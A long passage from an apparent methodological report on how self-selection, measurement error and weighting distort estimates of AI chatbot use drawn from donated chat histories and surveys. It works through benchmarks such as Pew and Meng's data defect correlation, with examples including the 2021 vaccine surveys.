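| Typical prompt is a short paragraph | 54 points more common in the survey |
| Typical prompt is one short sentence | 42 points less common in the survey |
| Kinds of task, median | 2 in the survey, 4 in the logs |

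Voncken argues that people remember their long, carefully written prompts and forget the quick ones. This is plausible, but part of the gap between survey answers and logs may come from how prompt length was defined. Any prompt of 20 words or fewer in the logs was counted as "one short sentence", while a respondent who usually types two brief sentences might reasonably call that a short paragraph.

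The gap in the number of tasks is also doubtful. The software that labelled the prompts labelled too many as brainstorming. In a test sample of 100 exchanges, a human reader found three cases of brainstorming and the software flagged about 13, so it wrongly flagged roughly 10% of the sample. Voncken counted a task for a donor if it accounted for at least five of their prompts and at least 10% of the total. Some donors may therefore have reached the threshold for brainstorming through errors alone.

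With 24 people on each side and no link between the two groups, it's impossible to tell how much of any gap comes from memory, definitions or differences between the people.

### Correcting the wrong error

This matters when a researcher uses a survey to correct donated data. If someone weighted Voncken's log donors to match the survey on prompt length, the few donors who usually write paragraphs would get very large weights, and those who type single sentences would get small ones. If the survey answers were wrong because people forget their short prompts, the weights would introduce the same error into accurate logs.

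The same could happen with KFF's figure for mental health use, which also rests on self-reports.

Suppose that 20% of chatbot users discussed their mental health with a chatbot in the past year. A researcher collects donated ChatGPT histories and has a benchmark from a large probability survey of chatbot users. The table shows three situations the researcher could be in.

| | Selection only | Measurement error only | Both |
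|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users who did this | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Donors who did this | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Donors whose files show it | 30% | 15% | 12% |
| Donors who say so in a survey | 30% | 12% | 18% |
| Survey benchmark | 20% | 12% | 12% |

With selection only, people who discuss their mental health are more likely to donate, but the files are complete and everyone answers surveys accurately. In this case, 30% of donors have such conversations in their files, and the benchmark is 20%. Weighting each of these donors by 0.67 and each of the others by 1.14 lowers the estimate to 20%, which is correct.

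In a case with measurement error only, the donors represent chatbot users perfectly, and 20% of both groups have discussed their mental health with a chatbot. But a quarter of these people did so only in deleted chats or on another service, so the donated files show 15%. In the survey, four in ten of the people who discussed their mental health don't report it, so the benchmark is 12%. The researcher concludes that the sample contains too many such people and weights them down, which moves the estimate from 15% to 12%, further from the true 20%. Although the sample needed no weighting, the weights will also distort other results, such as the share of users who feel lonely, if loneliness is correlated with discussing mental health.

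With both errors, the files and the benchmark each show 12%, so the researcher sees no gap to correct. But the true figure is 20%, and donors are one and a half times as likely as other users to have had these conversations.

Asking donors the same question as the benchmark survey helps to separate the errors, because the gap then splits into two parts:

*files − benchmark = (files − donors' answers) + (donors' answers − benchmark)*

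The first part compares two measurements of the same people, so it reflects measurement error. The second compares two groups answering the same question, so it reflects selection. In percentage points, the total gap in the table is 10 with selection only (0 + 10), 3 with measurement error only (3 + 0), and 0 with both (−6 + 6). In the last case, the researcher could see from the two parts that the agreement was a coincidence, because the errors cancel.

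Cheng and colleagues measured something like the first part for their 52 donors. To measure the second, they would need a probability sample of people who had answered the same question about roles.

The split also relies on donors being as candid in surveys as everyone else. People who donate their chat history may be more open about their mental health too. If so, their answers would be higher than the benchmark even if they used chatbots as other people do, and the researcher would mistake their candor for selection.

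## Which population and which unit should an estimate describe?

A researcher has to choose the population and the unit before correcting an estimate, because weights that work well for one choice can work badly for another. The health agency wants a share of US adults, whereas a chatbot company might want a share of conversations. A benchmark is only useful if it covers the same population and counts the same unit as the estimate.

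### Adults, chatbot users and ChatGPT users

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, and that 20% of those users used them for emotional support or advice. Pew's figure of 10% for all adults comes from the same answers, but is half as large because its denominator includes the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots.

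Donated chat histories can only provide a share of users, since everyone who donates one is a user. To get a share of adults, a researcher has to multiply that figure by the share of adults who use chatbots, which must come from another source.

The term "chatbot users" can also cover different groups. Of Pew's chatbot users, 31% use one less often than several times a week, so a study that recruits only frequent users misses nearly a third of them. A study of ChatGPT users, who make up 44% of adults, would miss at least one in ten chatbot users. And 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so a definition of "AI users" that includes them would cover more people than "chatbot users" does.

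Suppose a researcher has ChatGPT histories from a random sample of users, but weights them by age to match all US adults, as survey researchers normally do. Pew found that 57% of adults under 50, 28% of older adults, and 44% of adults overall used ChatGPT, which implies that about 55% of adults and 71% of ChatGPT users are under 50. Now suppose that 25% of the younger users and 10% of the older ones discuss their mental health with ChatGPT. Then 21% of users and 9% of all adults do so. The weighted estimate is 18%, which matches neither figure because it is the share we would see if every adult used ChatGPT and behaved like current users of their age.

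### Weighting AI users to the wrong population

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, measured how much this mistake matters in a real sample. In June 2026 Zou surveyed 1,999 US adults on Prolific who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou works for Profound, which sells software for tracking how brands appear in AI answers and so has a commercial interest in how people see this market. This calls for some caution about the findings on particular products, but less about the comparison of weighting methods.

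The difficulty is that no census counts AI users. Zou therefore built a target from population counts and adoption rates:

*share of AI users with trait x ∝ Σ N(a,e) × r(a,e) × Pr(x | a,e)*

Here *N(a,e)* is the number of adults in age band *a* with education level *e*, which Zou took from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The adoption rate *r(a,e)* is the share of that group who use AI, and *Pr(x | a,e)* is the share who have the trait, such as working in finance. Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of AI users in each group. Summing the product of all three terms over the groups, then rescaling so that the shares sum to 100%, gives the make-up of the AI-using population.

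Pew publishes adoption rates by age and by education, but Zou needed them for each combination of the two. Zou estimated these by adjusting them repeatedly until their averages matched both sets of published rates. Many different sets of rates would also match, so the rate for, say, graduates over 65 is partly a guess. The Pew report that Zou cites is from 2025, so its rates may also be out of date. It covers people who had ever used ChatGPT, while the survey covered people who had used any assistant in the past month.

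Zou then compared several sets of weights, including one that used raking (adjusting weights repeatedly until the sample matches several population totals at once) to match the general population. The table shows how many respondents did most of their tasks with each assistant. The last column gives the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate.

| Weights | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Effective sample size |
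|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 24.6% | 7.0% | 1,999 |
| AI users, by age and education | 58.2% | 25.4% | 7.0% | about 1,800 |
| AI users, by age, education and industry | 58.0% | 25.2% | 6.4% | about 1,320 |
| General population | 52.0% | 30.5% | 6.2% | about 620 |

Raking to the general population moved the estimates by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with the age and education weights for AI users. That average covers the three shares in the table and the share of users worried about how companies use their data. ChatGPT's share fell by about six points and Gemini's rose by about five, probably because the raking gave older people more weight and Gemini's main users are older (42 on average, against 38 for ChatGPT's). The raking also reduced the effective sample size by about two thirds. Only 72 respondents were 65 or over, so each of them represented many older adults,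 most of whom don't use chatbots.

Zou concludes that the choice of population matters far more than the weighting method. That holds among these weights, but the ones that agree all use the same adoption rates by age and education. If those rates are wrong, or if Prolific members differ from other AI users in ways that age, education and industry don't capture, these weights will be wrong even though they agree.

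As a rough check, we can divide the share of adults in Pew's survey who use each chatbot by the 49% who use any. This gives the approximate share of chatbot users who use each one, which we can compare with Zou's weighted figures.

| | Pew, ever use (share of chatbot users) | Zou, used in past month |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini | 49% | 77% |
| Copilot | 35% | 35% |
| Meta AI | 29% | 21% |
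| Grok | 16% | 20% |
| Claude | 12% | 34% |

Zou's figures should be somewhat lower than Pew's, because using something in the past month is a stricter test than ever using it. But Zou's figure for Gemini is more than 1.5 times Pew's, and the one for Claude is nearly three times Pew's. Both products may have grown in the four months between the surveys, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A more likely explanation is that people who do paid studies online try more AI tools than other users of the same age and education.

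Independent evidence suggests that demographic traits explain little about who uses AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked US workers which of their job tasks they used AI for. The task accounted for about 11% of the variation in use, and adding age, sex, race and education raised this to only 13%. Allowing for each worker's own general tendency to use AI raised it to 44%. Choosing the right target population doesn't help much if the traits that define it miss most of the differences between users.

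### People, conversations and messages

The same donated files can also give very different answers depending on what the researcher counts. Suppose donor *i* has *n* conversations, of which *m* are about mental health. A researcher could report:

- the share of donors with at least one such conversation, so that each donor counts as a yes or a no;
- the average of *m/n* across donors, so that each donor's habits count equally;
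- the total of all the *m*s divided by the total of all the *n*s, so that each conversation counts equally.

The agency needs the share of people. A share of conversations, such as Karnam and colleagues' 5.7% for mental health, weights a donor with 5,000 conversations fifty times as heavily as a donor with 100.

Heavy users account for an even larger share of messages than of conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds that users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, who were active on more days also held more conversations per day and sent more messages in each one, so these differences multiply. For example, if a light user has one conversation of three messages on each of two days a month, and a heavy user has three conversations of eight messages on each of 20 days, the light user sends 6 messages a month and the heavy user sends 480. If one user in ten is heavy, that tenth produces 77%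 of the conversations and 90% of the messages.

Message counts also give more weight to people who have had an account for longer. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The topics in a sample of messages could therefore shift as users gain experience, even if the mix of people stayed the same.

Bick and colleagues treat the number of chats about a work task as proportional to the product of three quantities: the task's share of all work, the share of workers doing it who use AI for it, and the number of chats it takes to get help with it once. Suppose editing and data analysis each make up 10% of work. Half of the people who edit use AI for it, with one chat each time, while a tenth of the people who analyse data do, with ten chats each time. Data analysis would then produce twice as many chats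 as editing, even though AI use is five times as common in editing. Chat counts alone can't show this difference in AI use, because people who never use AI for a task leave no chats.

Bick and colleagues found that their survey and published chat data differed greatly on which tasks AI helps with. Across 332 tasks, the correlation between the survey's shares and the company's was 0.11 for OpenAI, 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.10 for Microsoft. The unit is only part of the reason. OpenAI counts single messages, while Anthropic and Microsoft count whole conversations. The companies' classifiers also usually don't know the user's job. About 15% of the OpenAI messages were classified as editing documents, though only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which the official list of tasks includes it. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to polish a contract is drafting a legal document according to that list,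 but the classifier probably labels it as editing.

### How common is AI use in paid studies?

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, by Neil Sehgal, Manuel Tonneau and colleagues, shows how much the unit matters. It examines how often people on Prolific use AI to answer studies meant to measure what people think. Earlier estimates ranged from 0% to 35% and relied on self-reports or unreliable detection software.

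The researchers went back to the 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories to an earlier study and asked for their Prolific records, which list when each person started and finished every study. They received 425 records, of which 408 were usable. All 408 people had said they used ChatGPT at least weekly, and together they had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

The researchers found 12,564 submissions during which the person had sent ChatGPT at least one message, by matching times. They then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. A human reader agreed with the model's labels on 88 of 100 submissions. By this measure, 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total, involved AI assistance. But 68.4% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission.

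Both figures can be right because these workers had each taken part in about 1,750 studies. Someone who asked ChatGPT for help on only one submission in a thousand would have an 83% chance of doing so at least once in 1,750 submissions. The share of people who have *ever* done something grows with the length of the record, so a researcher who compares donors with three years of history to survey respondents asked about the past month will find a gap that selection did not cause. The agency's question therefore needs a time period, such as the past year, and the researcher needs to cut every donor's history to match.

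AI use was also very uneven across workers. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the workers, accounted for 64.1% of the affected submissions, averaging about 217 each. The other 387 workers averaged fewer than seven. The 1.00% therefore depends heavily on whether those 21 people happened to donate. The table shows what the two estimates would have been without them, and with twice as many people like them.

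| | Without the 21 | As observed | With 42 such people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who ever used AI on a study | 67% | 68% | 70% |
| Submissions with AI assistance | 0.4% | 1.0% | about 1.5% |

The share of workers hardly changes, while the share of submissions varies by a factor of almost four. Selection among a few heavy users can badly distort an estimate of how much of something happens but barely affect an estimate of how many people do it. Conversely, if people who had used AI once or twice were reluctant to donate, the share of workers would fall a lot and the share of submissions would hardly change.

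### Donors, non-donors and survey answers

Sehgal and colleagues asked people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to share their Prolific records too, so they could compare ChatGPT use between those who agreed and those who refused. The median was 0.252 conversations a day among the 425 who shared their records and 0.259 among the 342 who didn't, and both groups sent a median of 1.18 messages a day. The two groups also reported similar frequency of use.

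This is some reassurance about the second request, but it doesn't cover the 2,117 eligible people who never donated a ChatGPT history. Comparing medians could also miss the people who most affect the estimate. If ten workers who used AI on hundreds of studies had refused to share their Prolific records, the medians would be almost the same, but the estimated share of affected submissions might be much too low. The comparison also concerns ChatGPT use in general, while someone might want to hide using it on paid studies.

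The researchers also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers without screening for AI use. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. The other 1,996 took a list experiment, which lets people admit something without revealing it to the researcher. Each person saw statements about their recent Prolific activity and reported only how many were true. Some lists also included a statement about using AI. The difference in average count between lists with and without that statement gives an estimate of 14.2%. This is not significantly different from 11.3%, though the list experiment is imprecise, with a range of about 10% to 19%.

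The gap between 11% and 68% is partly due to the survey including people who rarely use ChatGPT, but that can't be the main explanation. In a follow-up with 500 of the survey's respondents, 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of weekly users had used AI on a study and nobody else had, the survey should have found about 43%.

Some respondents may have forgotten one or two occasions among hundreds of studies, or may not think that looking up a word counts as help. The donors may also have used AI more than other weekly users. The 68% is sensitive to labelling mistakes, because one wrongly labelled submission is enough to count a worker as having used AI. The 1.00% is less sensitive to them, because missed AI use partly offsets false detections.

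Sehgal and colleagues' donors are not typical AI users. They had completed more than ten Prolific studies and had used ChatGPT for at least a month, and 76.5% also used other AI services more than once a month, but the researchers didn't collect records from those services. The 1.00% estimate applies to ChatGPT use by established weekly users on Prolific. The researchers say that requiring weekly use probably raises the estimate relative to Prolific as a whole and that leaving out other chatbots lowers it, but they don't know which effect is larger.

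### Levels and relationships

Sometimes the aim is to learn how two things are related, not how common either is. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, each standard-deviation increase in a worker's daily ChatGPT use was associated with about twice the odds that a given submission involved AI. This finding would apply more widely if the relationship were similar among people who didn't donate their data. De León's Dutch comparison suggests that such relationships are often, but not always, similar in the two groups.

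Even an estimate of a relationship applies only to a particular population. Everyone in Sehgal and colleagues' analysis used ChatGPT weekly, so their result can't show how weekly users differ from people who open it twice a year. Their finding that AI assistance didn't increase over three years has a similar limit, because the 2023 records come from people who were still on Prolific and still using ChatGPT in 2026. If Prolific removed some of the people who relied most on AI assistance before then, or they left, the early rates are too low and could hide a decline.

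Researchers can also easily reverse a relationship by mistake. In Zou's survey, people who mainly used Claude were 33 on average, younger than the main users of ChatGPT or Gemini. Yet among respondents aged 18 to 24, fewer relied mainly on Claude than on Gemini, and far fewer than on ChatGPT. The average age describes Claude's users, so someone who wants to know what young people are exposed to needs the comparison among 18- to 24-year-olds, which a study that recruits only Claude users can't provide.

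### Benchmarks for AI use in 2026

For estimating shares of adults, Pew's survey is probably the best available benchmark. Pew recruits its panel by writing to random postal addresses and interviews some members by phone, so people who never go online can take part. Pew Research Center reports that 87% of the 5,854 members invited in February 2026 answered, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. The benchmark therefore depends on Pew's weighting to correct for nonresponse.

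The Real-Time Population Survey gives a higher figure than Pew's 49%, mostly because it covers a younger population and a later date. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 61.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024. People aged 65 or over make up about 23% of adults, and about three quarters of them told Pew that they never use chatbots. Without this age group, Pew's figure would be about 56%, and the Real-Time Population Survey found 57.9% in the quarter of Pew's survey.

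That agreement is encouraging, because the Real-Time Population Survey uses an opt-in panel. Its sample is recruited with quotas and raked to a large government survey, and the results come close to official figures on things that weren't adjusted for, such as work from home. Still, using it as a benchmark means correcting one opt-in sample with another.

Official statistics mostly count firms. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to a Census Bureau survey, whereas about 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for their jobs. A survey of senior leaders covered by the news site TechInformed estimated that 78% of the labour force worked in firms that had adopted AI. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because most firms are small. A few large adopters can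 therefore employ most workers, and many of their employees may not use AI.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives the topics of messages sent from individual accounts, based on a worldwide sample of 100,000 messages a month. Results for small groups, such as one topic in one US state, are less precise because they use only a small part of that sample. Anthropic (2026) publishes data on Claude conversations and on traffic from software that calls its models directly. It added a survey in April 2026 because it couldn't learn from usage records alone how people think AI is changing their work.

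| Benchmark | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | US adults | People under 18; use that people forget or don't admit |
| Bick and colleagues (Real-Time Population Survey) | US adults aged 18 to 64 | Older adults; people who don't join online panels |
| Allen (Census Bureau survey) | US firms | Personal use; how many workers in a firm use AI |
| OpenAI | Messages from individual ChatGPT accounts | Non-users; other chatbots; company accounts; Codex, its coding tool |
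| Anthropic | Claude conversations and software traffic | Non-users; other chatbots |

A researcher with donated ChatGPT histories could use Pew's survey for the share of adults who use ChatGPT, by age, and OpenAI's data to check whether the donors' messages cover the same topics as messages from individual accounts in general. The check works only if the researcher also counts messages and labels them the way OpenAI did. If the topics don't match, either the donors in general are unusual or only the heaviest users among them are. Recalculating the topic shares without the few heaviest users would help to tell which.

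## How does self-selection turn into error?

The size of the error from self-selection depends on how strongly the behaviour being studied affects people's chance of donating their data, and on how common that behaviour is. The arithmetic is simplest when people either show the behaviour or don't.

### When people with a behaviour donate more often

Suppose a city has 10,000 chatbot users, and 2,000 of them (20%) discuss their mental health with a chatbot. If 3% of those 2,000 people donate their histories to a researcher and 1% of the other 8,000 do, the researcher receives 60 histories from the first group and 80 from the second. So 43% of donors discuss their mental health with a chatbot, more than twice the true share.

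The *relative donation rate*, *k*, is how many times likelier people with a behaviour are to donate than people without it. In this city it is 3. If a share *p* of the population has the behaviour, its share among donors is

*kp / (kp + 1 − p)*

Only the ratio of the two donation rates matters. If 30% and 10% had donated instead of 3% and 1%, the researcher would have ten times as many histories, and the answer would still be 43%.

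| True share | Donors' share if *k* = 0.5 | if *k* = 1.5 | if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 60% | 75% |
| 20% | 11% | 27% | 43% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 0.15% | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.45% |

For a rare behaviour, the denominator is close to 1, so the donors' share is roughly *k* times the true share. The last row uses OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal planning or intent. If *k* is 3, the donors' figure would be only 0.3 percentage points too high, but it would triple an estimate of how many people are in danger. For a behaviour that half of users have, the same *k* gives an error of 25 points, but the estimate is only 1.5 times the true share.

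A researcher with a benchmark can work backwards. If *d* is the share among donors, then

*k = [d / (1 − d)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]*

For example, if selection caused the whole gap between George Mason University's 53.6% and KFF's 16%, people who use AI for their mental health would have been about six times as likely to end up in the George Mason sample as people who don't.

### An exact formula for the error

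The relative donation rate works only for yes-or-no behaviours. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula that also covers quantities such as hours of chatbot use per week. The derivation takes four steps.

Let *Y* be the outcome for each of the *N* people in the target population. Let *R* be 1 for a person whose data the researcher has, and 0 for everyone else. The average of *R* is then *f*, the fraction of the population in the data.

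1. The average outcome among people in the data is the sum of *R × Y* over the whole population, divided by the sum of *R*. Dividing the top and bottom by *N* turns this into the average of *RY* divided by *f*.
2. The error is this figure minus the population average of *Y*. Over a common denominator, it is (average of *RY* − *f* × average of *Y*) / *f*.
3. The part in brackets is the covariance of *R* and *Y*, which equals their correlation, *ρ*, times the standard deviation of *R* times the standard deviation of *Y*, written *σ*.
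4. Because *R* is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing this by *f* leaves √((1 − *f*)/*f*).

The result is

*error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ*

The formula is pure algebra, so it holds however people came to be in the data. Suppose four of ten people discuss their mental health with a chatbot, and five of the ten donate their data, including three of those four. The share is 60% among donors and 40% among all ten people. The correlation is 0.41, the second factor is 1 because exactly half the people donated, and the standard deviation is 0.49. Their product is 0.20, which matches the 20-point gap between the two shares.

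Meng calls *ρ* the *data defect correlation*. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the data and the measured outcome. It is positive when people with high values of the outcome are more likely to take part, and negative when they are less likely.

The second factor depends on how much of the population is missing. It is 0 when the data cover everyone, 1 when they cover half, about 10 when they cover 1%, and in the hundreds for a typical donation study. The third factor is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much people differ. If everyone used chatbots for the same number of hours, a single donor would be enough. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which peaks at 0.5 when half the population has the behaviour.

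### Why a tiny correlation matters

Suppose 1,000 people donate data from a population of 260 million adults. Half of the population has some habit, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Suppose the data defect correlation is 0.0005, which most people would round to zero. The second factor is √259,999, or about 510. The error is 0.0005 × 510 × 0.5, or about 12.7 percentage points, so about 63% of donors have the habit, compared with 50% of the population.

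The correlation looks negligible only because so few people donate. Of the 130 million adults with the habit, 627 donated (4.8 per million), compared with 373 of the 130 million without it (2.9 per million). Adults with the habit were about 1.7 times as likely to donate, which is an ordinary difference. Even if all 1,000 donors had the habit, the correlation would be only 0.002, because 259,999,000 adults, with and without the habit, would still be outside the data.

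Meng shows that random sampling also leaves a correlation, typically about 1/√(*N* − 1), which is 0.00006 for 260 million people. The correlation in the example is eight times that, so the error is eight times the typical error of a random sample of 1,000.

The *effective sample size* is another way to express this. A simple random sample of size *m* from a large population has an average squared error of *σ²/m*. The squared error of the donated data is *ρ² × (1 − f)/f × σ²*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

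*effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ²*

In the example, the effective sample size is about 15, meaning that for this one question the 1,000 donations are about as accurate as a random sample of 15 adults. Because the correlation is squared, halving it would quadruple the effective sample size. This effective sample size accounts for bias, whereas those in Zou's comparison of weights reflect only the precision lost to unequal weights.

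Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. Pooling all the polls before the vote might have given the opinions of about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. If Trump's supporters answered at a rate 0.1 percentage points lower than everyone else, those 2.3 million answers would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. Covering far more people doesn't necessarily help. With a correlation of 0.05, data on half of all eligible voters, about 115 million people, would also be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

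### What happens when more people donate

If the researcher kept advertising and recruited ten times as many donors, the new donors would probably resemble the first ones, so the relative donation rate would stay at 1.7 and the donors' share at 63%. But the margin of error would shrink, because researchers usually calculate it as if the donors were a random sample.

| Donors | Data defect correlation | Average error | Usual margin of error | Chance that the estimate's range includes the true 50% |
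|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00007 | 12.7 points | ±21 points | about 80% |
| 100 | 0.00016 | 12.7 points | ±9.5 points | about 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 12.7 points | ±3.0 points | almost zero |
| 10,000 | 0.0016 | 12.7 points | ±0.9 points | almost zero |

Collecting data from more volunteers narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove self-selection bias. With 20 donors, the interval is usually wide enough to include the true value despite the bias, but with 10,000 it is so narrow that it excludes the true value. Meng calls this the *big data paradox*.

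The correlation in the second column rises even though people's behaviour hasn't changed, because it depends on sample size as well as on who chooses to take part. Correlations from small and large studies are therefore not comparable.

### The vaccine surveys

Researchers can rarely calculate the data defect correlation for a real study, because they would need to know the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys from January to May 2021 with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) official count of adults who had received a first dose.

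| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | about 250,000 a week | about 75,000 every two weeks | about 1,000 per wave |
| Whom it could reach | Active Facebook users | Households whose email or mobile number the Census Bureau had | A standing panel recruited by post from random addresses |
| Overestimate by mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |
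| Overestimate if the CDC count was up to 5% off | 14 to 20 points | 11 to 17 points | 1 to 7 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10. The Census Bureau's survey also lost over 99% of its sample size by this measure. Axios–Ipsos's published ranges included the official figure in 10 of its 11 waves.

The Facebook survey was weighted for age and gender but not education or race, and it underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. Those gaps can't fully explain its error, because the Census Bureau weighted for both education and race and was still 14 points off. When Bradley and colleagues applied Facebook's simpler weighting to one wave of the Axios–Ipsos data, the estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's was 11 points too high at about the same time. This suggests that who entered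 the sample mattered more than the weights.

A small sample does not prevent error by itself. Of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked, two also missed the official figure. Axios–Ipsos probably did better because of how it recruited, which included giving internet access to panel members who had none. It also worded its question differently, asking whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have" as one of the answers. This may have made it easier for unvaccinated people to answer honestly.

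### Does bias grow with sample size?

Bradley and colleagues wrote that small biases are "compounded" as samples grow. The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that data quality matters more than quantity but objected to this wording. He argued that the two big surveys would have been just as biased if they had been smaller, so it would be more accurate to say that biases persist as samples grow.

Shiro Kuriwaki, a co-author of the paper, replied that this was exactly right, and that "compounded" meant that bias makes up a larger part of the total error as random error shrinks. Meng, another co-author, added that the paradox comes from people's mistaken belief that the usual margin of error covers every kind of error, not from the mathematics.

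The two sides therefore agree about the mathematics, but Gelman's wording is clearer. In the table of 20 to 10,000 donors, the error stays the same while the false confidence grows. Once the bias is larger than the random error, recruiting more donors in the same way is a poor use of money, unless the researcher needs them to study small groups or rare behaviours.

### The survey team's reply

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, responded to an earlier draft of the vaccine paper in *Big data, big problems*. They accepted that their survey overestimated vaccination but argued that its purpose was to spot changes over time and differences between places.

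The survey's researchers calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. The draft had put the survey's effective sample size at about 20, too few to include one person from each state. Both calculations can be right, because they concern different questions. A survey that overestimates vaccination by a similar amount in every state can still rank the states in roughly the right order.

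Reinhart and Tibshirani also showed that the data defect correlation can rise even when nobody's willingness to answer changes. In their example, half the population is keen on vaccines. The rest are half as likely to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey.

| Vaccinated among the keen half | True rate, everyone | Survey's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 18% | 3 points |
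| 80% | 60% | 72% | 12 points |

The error quadruples and the correlation nearly triples between the two rows, although each group answers at the same rate in both. The relative donation rate (here, for answering the survey) also rises from about 1.2 to 1.7. Bradley and colleagues had already given the same caution about the correlation, but Reinhart and Tibshirani think it undermines the correlation as a measure of a survey's quality.

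The example also helps explain a disagreement about trends. Bradley and colleagues found that the big surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, while Reinhart and Tibshirani found that the Facebook survey tracked the rise well in each state. In the example, the true rate rises by 45 points and the survey's estimate by 54. The estimate moves in the right direction at the right time but overstates the rise by a fifth. A study of keen chatbot users could similarly exaggerate how quickly a new habit spreads through the population.

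Their third objection is that the formula assumes the recorded answers are true. Suppose half the population is vaccinated, only vaccinated people respond, and half of them misread the question and answer no. The survey would correctly estimate 50%, so the calculated correlation would be zero despite extreme selection. A correlation calculated from the gap between a survey's estimate and a benchmark therefore reflects every source of error, not only selection.

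### What the formula can't supply

A researcher with only donated histories can't calculate the data defect correlation, because everyone in the data is a donor. In *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) test corrections in simulations at several levels of the correlation, and note that estimating it from volunteers requires outside information or modelling assumptions. Pew's survey could provide that information for the share of adults who use ChatGPT, but nobody has a comparable benchmark for what people type to a chatbot at night.

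A correlation for one outcome may also be wrong for another, even in the same data. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) calculated correlations for a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The organisers had picked respondents from an opt-in panel to resemble US adults. The average correlation across states was close to zero for voting for Kamala Harris and −0.0044 for voting for Donald Trump. Among respondents whom public records confirmed as voters, it was 0.0013 for Harris and −0.0030 for Trump. Anyone who checked the survey only against Harris's results among all respondents would have thought it almost unbiased.

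Donors could match the population on how often they use ChatGPT and still differ greatly in what they use it for. Bradley and colleagues argue that a survey that is inaccurate on one outcome isn't representative as a whole, so researchers who use it for other outcomes should have to justify doing so. That rule is reasonable, but researchers can't use it to calculate the size or direction of errors in the other outcomes.

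Researchers can sometimes borrow a correlation from an earlier study. Chooi corrected the 2024 estimates with the average correlation for Trump voters in the 2016 edition of the same survey, so the correction needed only information available before the election. The typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote fell from 13 points to 5. Part of the original error didn't come from selection, because about 13% of respondents named another candidate, weren't sure or didn't plan to vote. The correction worked because the survey, the candidate and the pattern of nonresponse were much the same eight years later, and Chooi warns that the correlation could shift in future.

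The sample was also about the same size both times. Suppose a researcher takes the correlation of 0.0005 from the study of 1,000 donors and applies it to a study of 10,000 donors recruited in the same way. The formula would give an expected error of 4 points, but the real error would still be 12.7. Chooi's estimate that Pennsylvania would need about 130,000 respondents for an effective sample of 1,000 is probably too low, because it also assumes that the correlation stays fixed as the sample grows. In the actual survey, the effective sample size was 19 for 4,222 people in Texas and 17 for 88 people in Wyoming.

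The relative donation rate is easier to reuse across studies because it doesn't depend on how many people donate. But it can also change as a behaviour spreads, as it did in the vaccination example, so a figure from 2024 might not apply to chatbot users in 2026.

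## What can weighting and calibration repair?

Researchers usually can't tell how much more likely chatbot users are to donate their data than other people are. But they can find out the donors' ages and weight the donors to match the population's age distribution. If chatbot users donate more often only because they are young, weighting by age removes all of the error. If they also donate more often than non-users of the same age, it removes only part of the error. If they donate less often than non-users of the same age, it can make the error larger.

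### Weighting by age

Suppose half of all adults are under 45, and 60% of those younger adults use a chatbot, compared with 30% of older adults. The true share of chatbot users among all adults is then 45%. A researcher asks people to donate their browsing histories, which they can do whether or not they use chatbots. Of the 1,000 people who donate, 800 are under 45.

Suppose also that, within each age group, chatbot users are as likely to donate as non-users. Then 480 of the 800 younger donors and 60 of the 200 older donors use a chatbot. That is 54% of all donors, nine points above the share in the population.

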